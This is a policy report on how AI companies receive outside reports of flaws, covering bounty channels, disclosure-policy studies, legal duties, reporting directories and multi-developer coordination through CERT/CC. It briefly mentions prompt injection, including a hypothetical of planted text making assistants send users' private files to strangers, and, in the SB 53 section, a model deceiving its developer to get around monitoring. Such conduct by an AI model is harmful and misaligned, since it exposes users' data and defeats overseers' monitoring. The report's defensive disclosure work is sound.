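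Other hosts run open-weight models on their own servers and charge for access. They can do more than a download site because they can add a filter or replace the model for all their customers at once. If a widely used model has a serious flaw, telling the largest few of these companies may protect more people than waiting for the developer's next release.

### How the channels vary

| Developer | Where its security bounty runs | Where a general jailbreak goes | Invitation or application |
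|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bugcrowd | Feedback form | Biology bounty |
| Anthropic | HackerOne | Email address | Biology bounty |
| Google | Its own site | Button in the product | Some hacking events |
| Microsoft | Its own portal | The same portal | Workplace Copilot bounty |
| Meta | Its own site | Not through the bounty | Not checked |
| SpaceXAI | HackerOne | Email address | None stated |

The three older companies run their own bounties, while the three that began as AI developers use an outside platform. The difference probably reflects the companies' histories more than any view about AI. Google has paid for reports of security flaws since 2010 and already had the staff and the website when it began accepting AI reports. Researchers who report through a platform may need an account and must follow its rules as well as the developer's. SpaceXAI, for example, asks people to test with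 an email address that HackerOne provides.

Microsoft's single portal is the easiest for an outsider, who only has to choose an option from a menu. Google's many forms suit people whose problem matches one of them exactly, such as a person whose face appears in a fake video, but they are confusing for someone with a new kind of flaw. With a single portal, though, a flood of AI-generated reports like the one Google's open-source programme received can delay both security and jailbreak reports.

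Payment depends much more on the kind of flaw than on the company. Google pays up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets planted text alter someone's Gmail account, but nothing under the same programme for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. Only OpenAI and Anthropic advertise large rewards for such jailbreaks, and only for biology and under an NDA. A researcher who depends on bounties for income therefore has little financial reason to look for dangerous jailbreaks in Gemini, Copilot or SpaceXAI's Grok.

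## How many developers publish a channel, and what obliges them to

All six developers compared above give outsiders a way to report at least conventional security flaws, but many other AI companies don't. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 of them (36%).

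Piao and colleagues took the companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The categories include foundation models, coding assistants and data science platforms. They excluded firms that only install a chatbot on their website or only sell advice about AI. For each company, they searched a collection of security.txt files, three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr) and the open web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents, one for each company that had a channel.

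Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no money, and 8% (21 companies) gave only an address or a form with a few lines of text. Piao and colleagues compare the 64% that had any of these channels with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run a bounty. The gap in bounties alone is much wider, at 40% against 72%. But the Fortune 100 are the largest companies in America and many AI vendors are young, so size may explain much of the difference.

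Someone who finds a flaw in a well-known model is more likely to have a channel for reporting it than these averages suggest. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot, so their makers may have less reason to expect reports.

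The 36% figure could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 96 companies probably had a contact that the search missed, though a person with a flaw to report would probably miss it too. But Piao and colleagues didn't send any test reports, so a company with an abandoned mailbox counts as having a channel. Gartner's lists also favour established products, and a preliminary look at smaller firms, which add bought-in AI to simpler products, suggested that their policies don't yet mention AI flaws.

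### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

A company can have a channel without having thought about AI flaws. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned them, including about half of the model providers. Piao and colleagues sorted all the companies into three groups and subdivided one of them, the proactive group.

| Group | Companies | How they treat reports of AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
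| Proactive: active supporters | 9 | Explain in detail what they want, often with separate rules or a separate channel | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face |
| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | List AI products or flaws in their ordinary policy, with little explanation | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| Proactive: back channel | 8 | Keep AI problems out of the main programme but give another place to send them | OpenAI, Cohere, GitHub |
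| Silent | 115 | Have a channel but don't mention AI | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for most of the third group, because the 96 companies without a channel haven't refused reports, and a researcher who reaches the right employee may be well received. Only seven of the 264 companies refuse AI reports outright, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

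The silent companies are harder to judge because some, like Cursor, fix AI flaws anyway. Forty-nine of the silent companies take reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose forms include a category for language model flaws. The platform added that category, so it doesn't show that the company accepts such reports. Asking the company first could save the sender days of work on a full write-up.

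Hugging Face and Amazon both have policies that cover AI flaws, which helps anyone who couldn't find a contact through security.txt. Hugging Face says that its categories of AI flaw aren't exhaustive and that it watches for new kinds of threat. Amazon describes some problems with a model's answers as "responsible AI usage" issues with no clear effect on security, so a harmful answer from an Amazon model is unlikely to earn a bounty.

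The groups are based on policies as of August 2025. OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty and would probably now count as an active supporter.

### What the policies accept

The policies contain 140 statements that place a particular kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The counts below, from Piao and colleagues, cover the kinds researchers are most likely to ask about.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
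|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model theft | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Three of the eleven policies accept jailbreaks. That is 27%, but it would be 36% if one more of the eleven did, so percentages can mislead here. It is safer to say that the policies clearly favour security flaws over bad output, and that companies disagree about prompt injection and harmful content. The other 253 companies don't say whether they want jailbreak reports.

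Of the companies that explained why they exclude some AI flaws, eight wanted proof of a measurable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, and five said it was hard to reproduce. Only two said they couldn't fix the problem directly, so that is not the usual reason for turning AI reports away, although OpenAI and Google have both claimed in some form that jailbreaks are unfixable.

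Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing chatbot answers relative to data leaks that drew little attention. Better data might reduce this mismatch, but it is large enough that some of it might remain.

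Of 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws. Nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaws.

### The gap in safe harbour

A safe harbour clause appears in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. In total, roughly 54 companies have one, or one in five of the whole sample. The rest publish no promise not to sue people who test their products.

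Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause a company to add legal protection. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to include the other clauses, except a contact, which every policy gives. For example, 65% of policies that mention AI promise a response time, compared with 31% of those that don't. A company with lawyers and a dedicated security team is likely to write all of these clauses and to notice that its AI products need a mention. Piao and colleagues counted safe harbour only where it had its own subheading, so they may have missed legal protection promised elsewhere in a policy.

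The 67% is the share of these companies whose policies have the clause, but the clause may not protect people who test for jailbreaks. Anthropic's, for example, does not cover that testing.

### How quickly the policies changed

Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI-related wording at 46 companies, using archived web pages and the platforms' change logs. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. More than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025, seven of them mentioning AI for the first time.

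Companies often acted years after academics had described a problem. Researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its answers in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Earlier reports might still have qualified under general wording, as thefts of confidential data. The study leaves out what companies do in private, including their internal testing and the ten bounties whose scope only invited researchers can see.

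### The promises of 2023

Companies had a political reason to revise their policies in 2023. That July the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. One commitment was to create bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclose weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

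This promise was narrow. A company could keep it by running an invitation-only contest, without publishing a contact. For the first seven companies, it covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and for later signatories, only models more powerful than their own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using documents they had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for creating a bounty, contest or prize for AI weaknesses and another for including AI in an existing bounty. The average score was 34.4%, among the lowest of the eight commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got both points. Eight companies got neither: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

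The average is too harsh, because the commitment let companies choose between two things and the scoring required both. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each got one point, which should be enough to keep the promise. By that standard, half the companies kept it. The rest published no evidence that they had, though some may have complied without saying so. Salesforce, for example, ran a bug bounty but didn't say whether it covered AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no credit.

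Some companies may also have acted late. Piao and colleagues found that by August 2025 the policies of Apple and Nvidia listed AI products or flaws. Both companies had scored zero in the earlier study, but the two studies used different tests, and a policy can mention AI without offering a reward.

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six months. This would be easy for reporting channels, since the evidence could be a single web address.

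### What the Future of Life Institute's gradings add

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety grading covered bounties at seven AI companies. Only Anthropic offered to pay for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had given selected safety researchers early access to its models but had announced no payment, and Google and Meta paid for other kinds of AI flaws. The institute listed nothing for DeepSeek, Z.ai or xAI.

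The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no public bug bounty at four of them: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which all develop open-weight models. As in 2025, the lack of a bounty doesn't rule out an ordinary security contact.

The index doesn't grade reporting channels separately. Bounties are one of six items under risk assessment, and the seven expert reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each item.

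| Company | Grade for risk assessment | Bounty in the institute's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Biology jailbreaks and security flaws |
| OpenAI | C+ | Biology jailbreaks |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | AI security flaws and abuse |
| Meta | D+ | Privacy and security flaws |
| xAI | D- | Conventional security flaws only |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | F | None found |

The four companies without a bounty are also the only ones with an F. The missing bounty can't explain much of that grade, because it is only one of six items, and the other five cover internal tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. A company that neglects those is likely to neglect bounties too.

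xAI had no entry in 2025 and has one in 2026, but this is less of a change than it may appear, because its programme explicitly excludes model behaviour, the index's main focus under this heading. OpenAI did make a real change, moving from unpaid early access to a $25,000 reward for biology jailbreaks.

The evidence also has gaps. For OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute lists the biology bounty but not the safety bounty, which opened more than two months before the cut-off. In its summary, the institute credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but according to its own evidence, Meta's AI bounty covers only privacy and security problems. The evidence is therefore a better guide than the summary for choosing a channel, though it needs checking against the company's current rules.

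Meta pays $500 to $30,000 for qualifying AI flaws and takes reports through GitHub, its developer site and llamausereport@meta.com. The institute notes that Meta hadn't updated these routes since it released its Muse Spark model, so a researcher should confirm the address before sending anything sensitive. Meta's safe harbour applies only to people who follow all of its rules, including giving the company reasonable time to investigate before they publish.

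Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's wider finding that the leading companies have weakened earlier promises, including promises to pause development. Their bounties have grown over the same period. A voluntary promise to run a bounty is more likely to last than one to pause, because a bounty costs a large company little and helps it find flaws, while a company that pauses could lose its position in the market.

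### What the law required in December 2026

Three sets of rules bear on whether an AI developer must publish a contact. In December 2026, none legally required developers to publish a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

| Rules | Public contact for flaws | Reports to government | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required for security vulnerabilities, but not yet | Required for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Government reports since 11 September 2026; public contact from 11 December 2027 |
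| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories promise a public disclosure procedure and a secure channel for security issues | Signatories promise to report serious incidents | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Only a general way to contact the developer | Required for critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |

*California SB 53* (2025), as enacted in September, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". An ordinary customer service form would seem to satisfy this. The law doesn't require a security team to read the messages, or anyone to reply.

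The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Most such incidents involve death, injury or very large losses. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions but hasn't yet led to harm doesn't qualify. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office must review incident reports from developers, who have 15 days to file them, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public, so a researcher has good reason to tell the developer as well.

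The EU code requires more, but only of companies that choose to sign it. Following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement for general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security section covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

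The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as examples of how a company might monitor a model after release, so signatories can choose other methods. They are more firmly bound to have a public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would make the risk worse. A biological weapons jailbreak would easily fit that exception.

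This limit appears in a passage about independent evaluators whom the company has given special access. The same passage protects them from legal retaliation. Someone who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account can cite the public procedure, but can't be sure either protection applies to them.

The chapter separately calls for secure channels through which third parties can report security issues, although a signatory may use another method that achieves the same aim. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

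Of the three, only the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will legally require manufacturers to provide a public contact for reporting flaws. *Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes the act's security requirements as applying to practically all information technology products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They report through a website that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the first deadlines are 24 and 72 hours, and the duty also covers products that were on sale before the act applies in full.

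The public-facing duties start later, and HackerOne's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives 11 December 2027 as the date by which manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a monitored point of contact. Black Duck, a software security company, advises opening the contact early, because an outsider's message may trigger the deadline for reporting to the authorities. Both companies sell services in this area and benefit if manufacturers feel urgency, but the advice is sensible, because a manufacturer is unlikely to report an attack within 24 hours if the warning is sitting in a sales inbox.

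It isn't settled how much of this applies to AI models. The act covers software and hardware products and their "remote data processing solutions", a definition repeated in a related European Union (2026) regulation. It appears to cover an assistant that people install on a phone or laptop, including the servers the app depends on. It is less certain whether the act covers a model that people reach only through a website.

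The 2027 deadline should still reduce the number of AI companies with no security contact, at least among those that sell in Europe. Many large German companies published security.txt files while the new EU laws were pending. But the act covers product security, and a company could probably comply with a policy that excludes jailbreaks. Eight of the policies in Piao and colleagues' sample already exclude them.

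## Directories of AI reporting channels

A directory is a published list of many organisations' reporting channels and what each channel accepts. Someone with a jailbreak that works on three companies' models could look up all three channels in one place. The researcher still has to send the report to each company directly.

Directories are easy to confuse with bounty platforms, incident databases and routing services. A bounty platform mainly lists the programmes it hosts. *VDPCollect* (Decker and Hantke, 2026) counted 460 public programmes on HackerOne, 201 on Bugcrowd and 326 on Huntr, which specialises in AI. Google and Microsoft take reports on their own sites, which a researcher who searches only the platforms may miss.

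An incident database records things that have already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database (AIID), for instance, collects cases reported in the news. Others can learn from a case added there, but the developer may never see it.

A routing service takes one report and sends it to several organisations. Longpre and Appel proposed a central one in 2025, called a Disclosure Coordination Center. A routing service's failures can be harder to notice than a directory's. An email to a dead address from a directory may bounce, but if a routing service fails to deliver a report, the researcher may go on believing that the developer knows about the flaw.

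### Existing directories

Bug Bounties, an open-source directory that Alicia Sykes maintains, covers companies of every kind. In May 2026 it listed 3,030 programmes, of which about half paid rewards and about a third offered a safe harbour. A new entry needs only a company name and a web address. The scope, contact and excluded testing methods are optional, so an entry may not show whether the company wants jailbreak reports.

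FireBounty (2023) is far larger, with 176,669 policies. It includes security.txt files that a program has collected from websites, and its entry for Anthropic is a copy of the company's file. The entry gives researchers an address, but they have to open the linked policy to learn that Anthropic's security team doesn't take jailbreak reports.

The volunteer project disclose.io offers a list and a lookup tool. According to its *Project Directory*, a user enters a web domain, an internet address or the name of a software package, and the tool searches security.txt files, domain records, bounty platforms and the project's own database for a contact. It suits someone who knows which product is faulty but not who runs it.

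Small handmade tables are often closer to what an AI researcher needs than general directories, which rarely list whether a bounty covers jailbreaks. The *LLM safety starting point hub*, an undated page of links, has a table of four companies with a column for this. It shows "yes" for Anthropic and a question mark for OpenAI, Meta and Google. The table lists Anthropic's top reward as $15,000, which was correct between August 2024 and May 2025, so it probably dates from then.

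The resources page of the FLARE-AI tool comes closest to a directory for AI. Longpre and colleagues list 15 reporting systems there, run by AI developers, databases and coordinators, and explain when to use each. Readers can sort the list by type of organisation and by the kinds of flaw accepted. The list is short compared with the 168 AI companies that Piao and colleagues found to have some kind of channel, and not all of its 15 entries are run by AI developers.

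### What the FLARE-AI study found

Before building the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to organisations such as CERT/CC, CISA, AIID and MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found.

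The study describes five problems:

1. Channels are hard to find, and their procedures are unclear.
2. Organisations accept different flaws and sort them into categories that don't match.
3. Forms ask for different information and often leave out details that the recipient needs.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who are affected.
5. Few forms tell people what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence.

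Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The paper gives no number, so it's unclear how common the problem is. The finding is still striking because these researchers worked on AI flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most detailed reporting rules in the industry.

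Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC's form and AIID's form accept anonymous reports. Someone who broke a developer's usage policy to find a flaw may therefore have to choose between giving their name and reporting to someone other than the developer. Nine of the 12 systems allow the flaw to become public in some way.

The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53, on MITRE's form. MITRE requires only 15 of its fields, while CISA requires 18 to 20 and OpenAI requires 4. The number of fields is a poor measure of how much information a form collects. OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 kinds of information, while the 10 fields on the form of AIAAIC, an independent collection of AI incidents, cover 9.

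The questions missing from a form can matter more than its length. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products, in several versions and modes. Developers in the study said they need these details to fix a flaw, but most forms have only a field for the model's name or a general text box. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, because that makes a fix more urgent, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

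The study describes problems that its own team was building a tool to solve. It examined the questions on the forms, not what happens to the reports. One of the 12 systems, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has no public form. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, which anyone can check by opening a few of the forms.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. It uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. For example, a jailbreak that an attacker could use but that has not yet caused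 harm would be a vulnerability.

This way, reporters don't need to know security terms, because most people can say whether anyone has been hurt. On a company's form, they may have to say whether a problem is an incident or a vulnerability, and even security specialists disagree about how to classify jailbreaks.

The tool then requires six pieces of information:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system affected
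- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the date and time

Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to reveal who the reporter is. The tool has up to 30 fields and shows only those that fit the reporter's earlier answers. Other optional fields include the steps to reproduce the flaw, the conversation ID and how often the flaw appears.

At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file that both people and programs can read. The tool preselects recipients based on the report, such as the developer of the model named in it, and the reporter decides which ones should get it. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for attackers.

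The paper describes a tool that sends one report to any of dozens of organisations, but the version released on 1 July is a demo that delivers to only a few that have agreed to receive reports, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For the others, the demo produces a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one working connection, to the system CERT/CC uses to handle reports.

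Until developers' connections to FLARE-AI work, the tool is most useful for writing a report and finding out who should get it. Unless the tool clearly confirms delivery, a researcher should also download the report and send it through the developer's own channel, because choosing a company's name on the final screen doesn't prove that the company received it.

If the routing becomes complete, it could save a lot of work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. But it would also make a poor report easier to send to all twelve. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes can struggle with large numbers of reports, many of them not serious. Google has already had to stop accepting product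 vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty for that reason. A directory adds less to this problem because each report still takes some effort to send.

### What a good entry contains

A directory entry should tell researchers what they would otherwise have to look up in the company's policy. It should name the developer and the products covered, say which flaws the channel accepts and refuses, and give the address and any platform that hosts the channel. It should also state the confidentiality terms, the safe harbour and the promised response time. It should include the source page and the date of the last check so that readers can judge whether to trust the rest. Piao and colleagues found that policies also restrict who may take part and what testing they may do, so an entry should mention any unusual limits.

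Directory entries need exact product names. Decker and Hantke matched disclosure programmes to popular websites and found one that included the Swedish site of the telecoms company Telenor but not its main .com site. An entry that said only "Telenor" could lead someone to test a site without permission.

A directory needs to take even more care with the kinds of flaw, because companies describe them in their own words. None of the four platforms that Decker and Hantke studied in detail uses standard terms, and the two researchers used a language model to extract the categories from the written rules. A directory should use one set of terms throughout but check them against each company's exclusions. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four types of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme, so a simple "yes" under "prompt attacks" would mislead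 anyone reporting the fourth type.

A directory is also more useful if it labels "refuses", "doesn't say" and "not checked" separately, because a blank cell could mean any of the three. A researcher might reasonably write to a company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks, but should look elsewhere if the policy excludes them.

The entry below is for Anthropic's security bounty. Anthropic's other channels have different terms (one requires an NDA and another pays nothing), so they need their own entries.

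| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Products | Anthropic's infrastructure and code, including Claude Code |
| Flaws accepted | Security vulnerabilities, with a working demonstration |
| Flaws refused | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; also denial-of-service attacks, social engineering and physical break-ins |
| Where to send refused safety reports | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com; other Anthropic pages give usersafety@anthropic.com |
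| Address | Anthropic's bounty page, or the direct submission form linked in its security.txt file |
| Platform | HackerOne |
| Who can report | Anyone not on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions |
| Testing limits | Use a HackerOne email address for test accounts; don't attack other people's accounts |
| Payment | Yes, for the first reproducible report of a flaw |
| Confidentiality | Tell nobody about the flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing; reporting similar flaws to other companies is allowed |
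| Safe harbour | For good-faith research that follows the policy, as judged by Anthropic; not clearly for jailbreak testing |
| Response time | Acknowledgement within three working days; no deadline for a fix |
| Source pages | Bounty policy on HackerOne, version of 7 May 2026; security.txt file |
| Date checked | June 2026 for the submission form |
| Check again by | 31 December 2026, when the security.txt file expires |

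Most of this information comes from a single policy that Anthropic published on HackerOne. The safety address was harder to establish because Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still listed the older one in June 2026. Listing both addresses in a directory would show researchers the conflict, which they need to know about. The maintainer could also ask Anthropic which address it prefers and record the answer with its date.

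By December 2026 the last check was about six months old, so this entry was itself due for another.

### How entries go out of date

The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) lists what seven developers offered for universal jailbreaks and other model flaws. Its table was a reasonable guide at the time, but by December 2026 it lacked several channels.

| Developer | Table of July 2025 | Later terms |
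|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, by application | Up to $35,000 for biology jailbreaks, by application; also an open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | Early access for selected researchers, with no payment announced | $25,000 for biology jailbreaks, by application, raised to $50,000 in July 2026; also an open safety bounty |
| Google | Some AI flaws accepted under the abuse programme; jailbreaks excluded | A separate AI programme since October 2025; jailbreaks still excluded |
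| Meta | Privacy and security flaws only | The same limit in 2026 |
| xAI | None | No bounty for jailbreaks, but a safety address by February 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | No public bounty found by June 2026 |

OpenAI's row changed the most. The old table listed no bounty for finding a way to hijack a ChatGPT agent, although OpenAI had opened one to everyone in March 2026. The rows for Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai barely changed, so checking every company on a fixed timetable would often mean rereading terms that had stayed the same.

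The xAI row has a different weakness. "None" was still accurate for jailbreak bounties in 2026, but xAI had an address for unpaid jailbreak reports. A researcher reading the list could wrongly conclude that there was nowhere to send one. Listing the address and marking it "unpaid" would be more useful.

Web addresses change too. Longpre and colleagues' paper lists an Anthropic submission form that they accessed in July 2025. Anthropic replaced the form in May 2026, about two months before the paper was presented at a conference in Seoul. The paper gives the access date for each form, so readers can see that a link may be outdated and look for a newer one.

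FireBounty's copy of Anthropic's security.txt file was out of date in another way. In March 2026 it still showed an expiry date of 31 December 2025. The linked form probably still worked then, since the old programme stayed open until May, but readers couldn't tell that from the file. The entry also gave its collection date as July 2023, so readers had even less reason to trust it.

### Keeping a directory current

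Automatic collection is the easiest way to keep a large directory current. Bug Bounties gathers its data every night from HackerOne, Bugcrowd and other sources, so it can add a new programme within a day. But according to its instructions for contributors, validation compares the files with a template, which can catch a missing company name but not an unread mailbox. One of its sources is the disclose.io database, so an error there can spread to Bug Bounties overnight and appear newly checked.

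The disclose.io project relies on its users for corrections. According to *disclose.io/platforms*, they can report a missing entry or a changed address through GitHub, a site for sharing code, or directly to the maintainers. A person can notice that a policy has started to exclude jailbreaks, which a simple link checker would miss, but the entry can go out of date if nobody notices. When the software index ecosyste.ms checked the project's database of programmes on 6 October 2025, nobody had changed it for 11 weeks. Volunteers don't always fall behind, though. The project's *Bug Bounty Platforms* (2026), which lists platforms rather than individual companies, was updated on 25 November 2026.

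A live lookup searches for the contact each time someone asks, so it doesn't store addresses that may go out of date. This works well if the company keeps its own files current, but when two of the company's pages conflict, a lookup can't show which is correct. It may also miss instructions written in ordinary prose, like those in xAI's file.

Developers could also maintain their own entries. They are the first to know when an address changes, and they want reports to reach the right place. But a company might overstate its safe harbour, so someone independent should compare the entry with the published terms. Anthropic's conflicting safety addresses show that even a company that wants reports can forget to update one of its pages.

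A directory of AI developers' reporting channels would probably work best as a short list that software monitors and a person checks. HackerOne keeps dated versions of its programmes' policies, and the log for Anthropic's old programme shows that the closure notice was posted on 7 May 2026. Software could monitor pages like this and alert the maintainer to any change, but a person should decide what the new wording means for each kind of flaw. If a directory covered 20 developers with four pages each, and each page took five minutes to read, a full check would take less than seven hours. A maintainer could manage that once a month, but a monthly check of a directory with thousands of entries would be impossible.

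Because the maintainer will still miss some checks, the directory should hide an entry's address once its "check again by" date passes, but keep the link to the company's policy. The researcher then spends a few minutes finding the current contact, instead of sending details of an unfixed flaw to a mailbox the company may have abandoned.

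## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

Even with a directory of contacts, someone who finds a flaw in three developers' models has to report it to each of them, because developers rarely share reports with one another. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at the institute that houses CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who spot a problem in one model aren't looking across all the other companies whose models might have it.

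### How much form-filling one flaw takes

Suppose a researcher finds that planted text can make assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI send a user's private files to a stranger. The researcher reports this to all three companies, and to CERT/CC in case other assistants are affected. Longpre and colleagues counted the fields on each reporting form between July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced its form.

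| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| All four together | 30–31 | 49–68 |
| FLARE-AI, the shared form | 6 | 17–30 |

The four forms require at least 30 answers, five times as many as FLARE-AI requires. If someone fills in every field, the four forms are only two to three times as long as FLARE-AI's.

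Filling in all 30 fields takes less typing than the total suggests. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that the forms require largely the same information, so much of it can be pasted from one to the next. A researcher who reports the flaw to CERT/CC may not need the other three forms, because a coordinator's job is to contact the affected companies. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields, compared with 17 on the three developers' forms, and the number stays at 13 even if the flaw affects eight companies. FLARE-AI's six fields replace the rest only if the tool can deliver the report to every recipient, which its July 2026 demo couldn't do.

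The count also leaves out the slower work of reading four sets of rules, answering questions from four teams and keeping track of who has fixed what. The three developers' forms are no use for reporting a jailbreak, because they belong to security programmes that exclude jailbreaks.

### What CERT/CC does with a report

The researcher starts by filling in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* with the product, its version, how the attack works and what it requires. The researcher can use a pseudonym, but CERT/CC passes contact details to the affected companies unless the researcher objects on the form.

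CERT/CC sends an email with a tracking number and marks the report as pending, according to its *Submitting a case*. CERT/CC tells users they can expect a response within three days. To follow the case or talk to the companies, researchers need an account on VINCE, the website where CERT/CC, the researcher and the companies discuss a case. They can open an account later with the same email address.

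CERT/CC's staff and AISIRT then review the report. If they accept it, the case gets a number beginning with VU#. If they decline, the researcher can ask them to reconsider, for example if a company has stopped cooperating.

Next, CERT/CC brings the affected companies into the case. According to CERT/CC's *Reporter FAQ*, every participant can read the original report. If a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, all eight can therefore read about it and test their own models. The researcher should leave out any dangerous output, because the companies don't need it to start. The form also has a box for comments that CERT/CC doesn't share with the companies.

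During the embargo, which lasts 45 days by default, the companies work on their fixes. CISA runs a similar programme, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* gives the goal as simultaneous publication by the agency, the companies and the researcher. If a company doesn't respond, CERT/CC keeps trying but can publish without it. A researcher working alone can do the same, but a company will find it harder to ignore a coordinator that has published vulnerability notes for decades.

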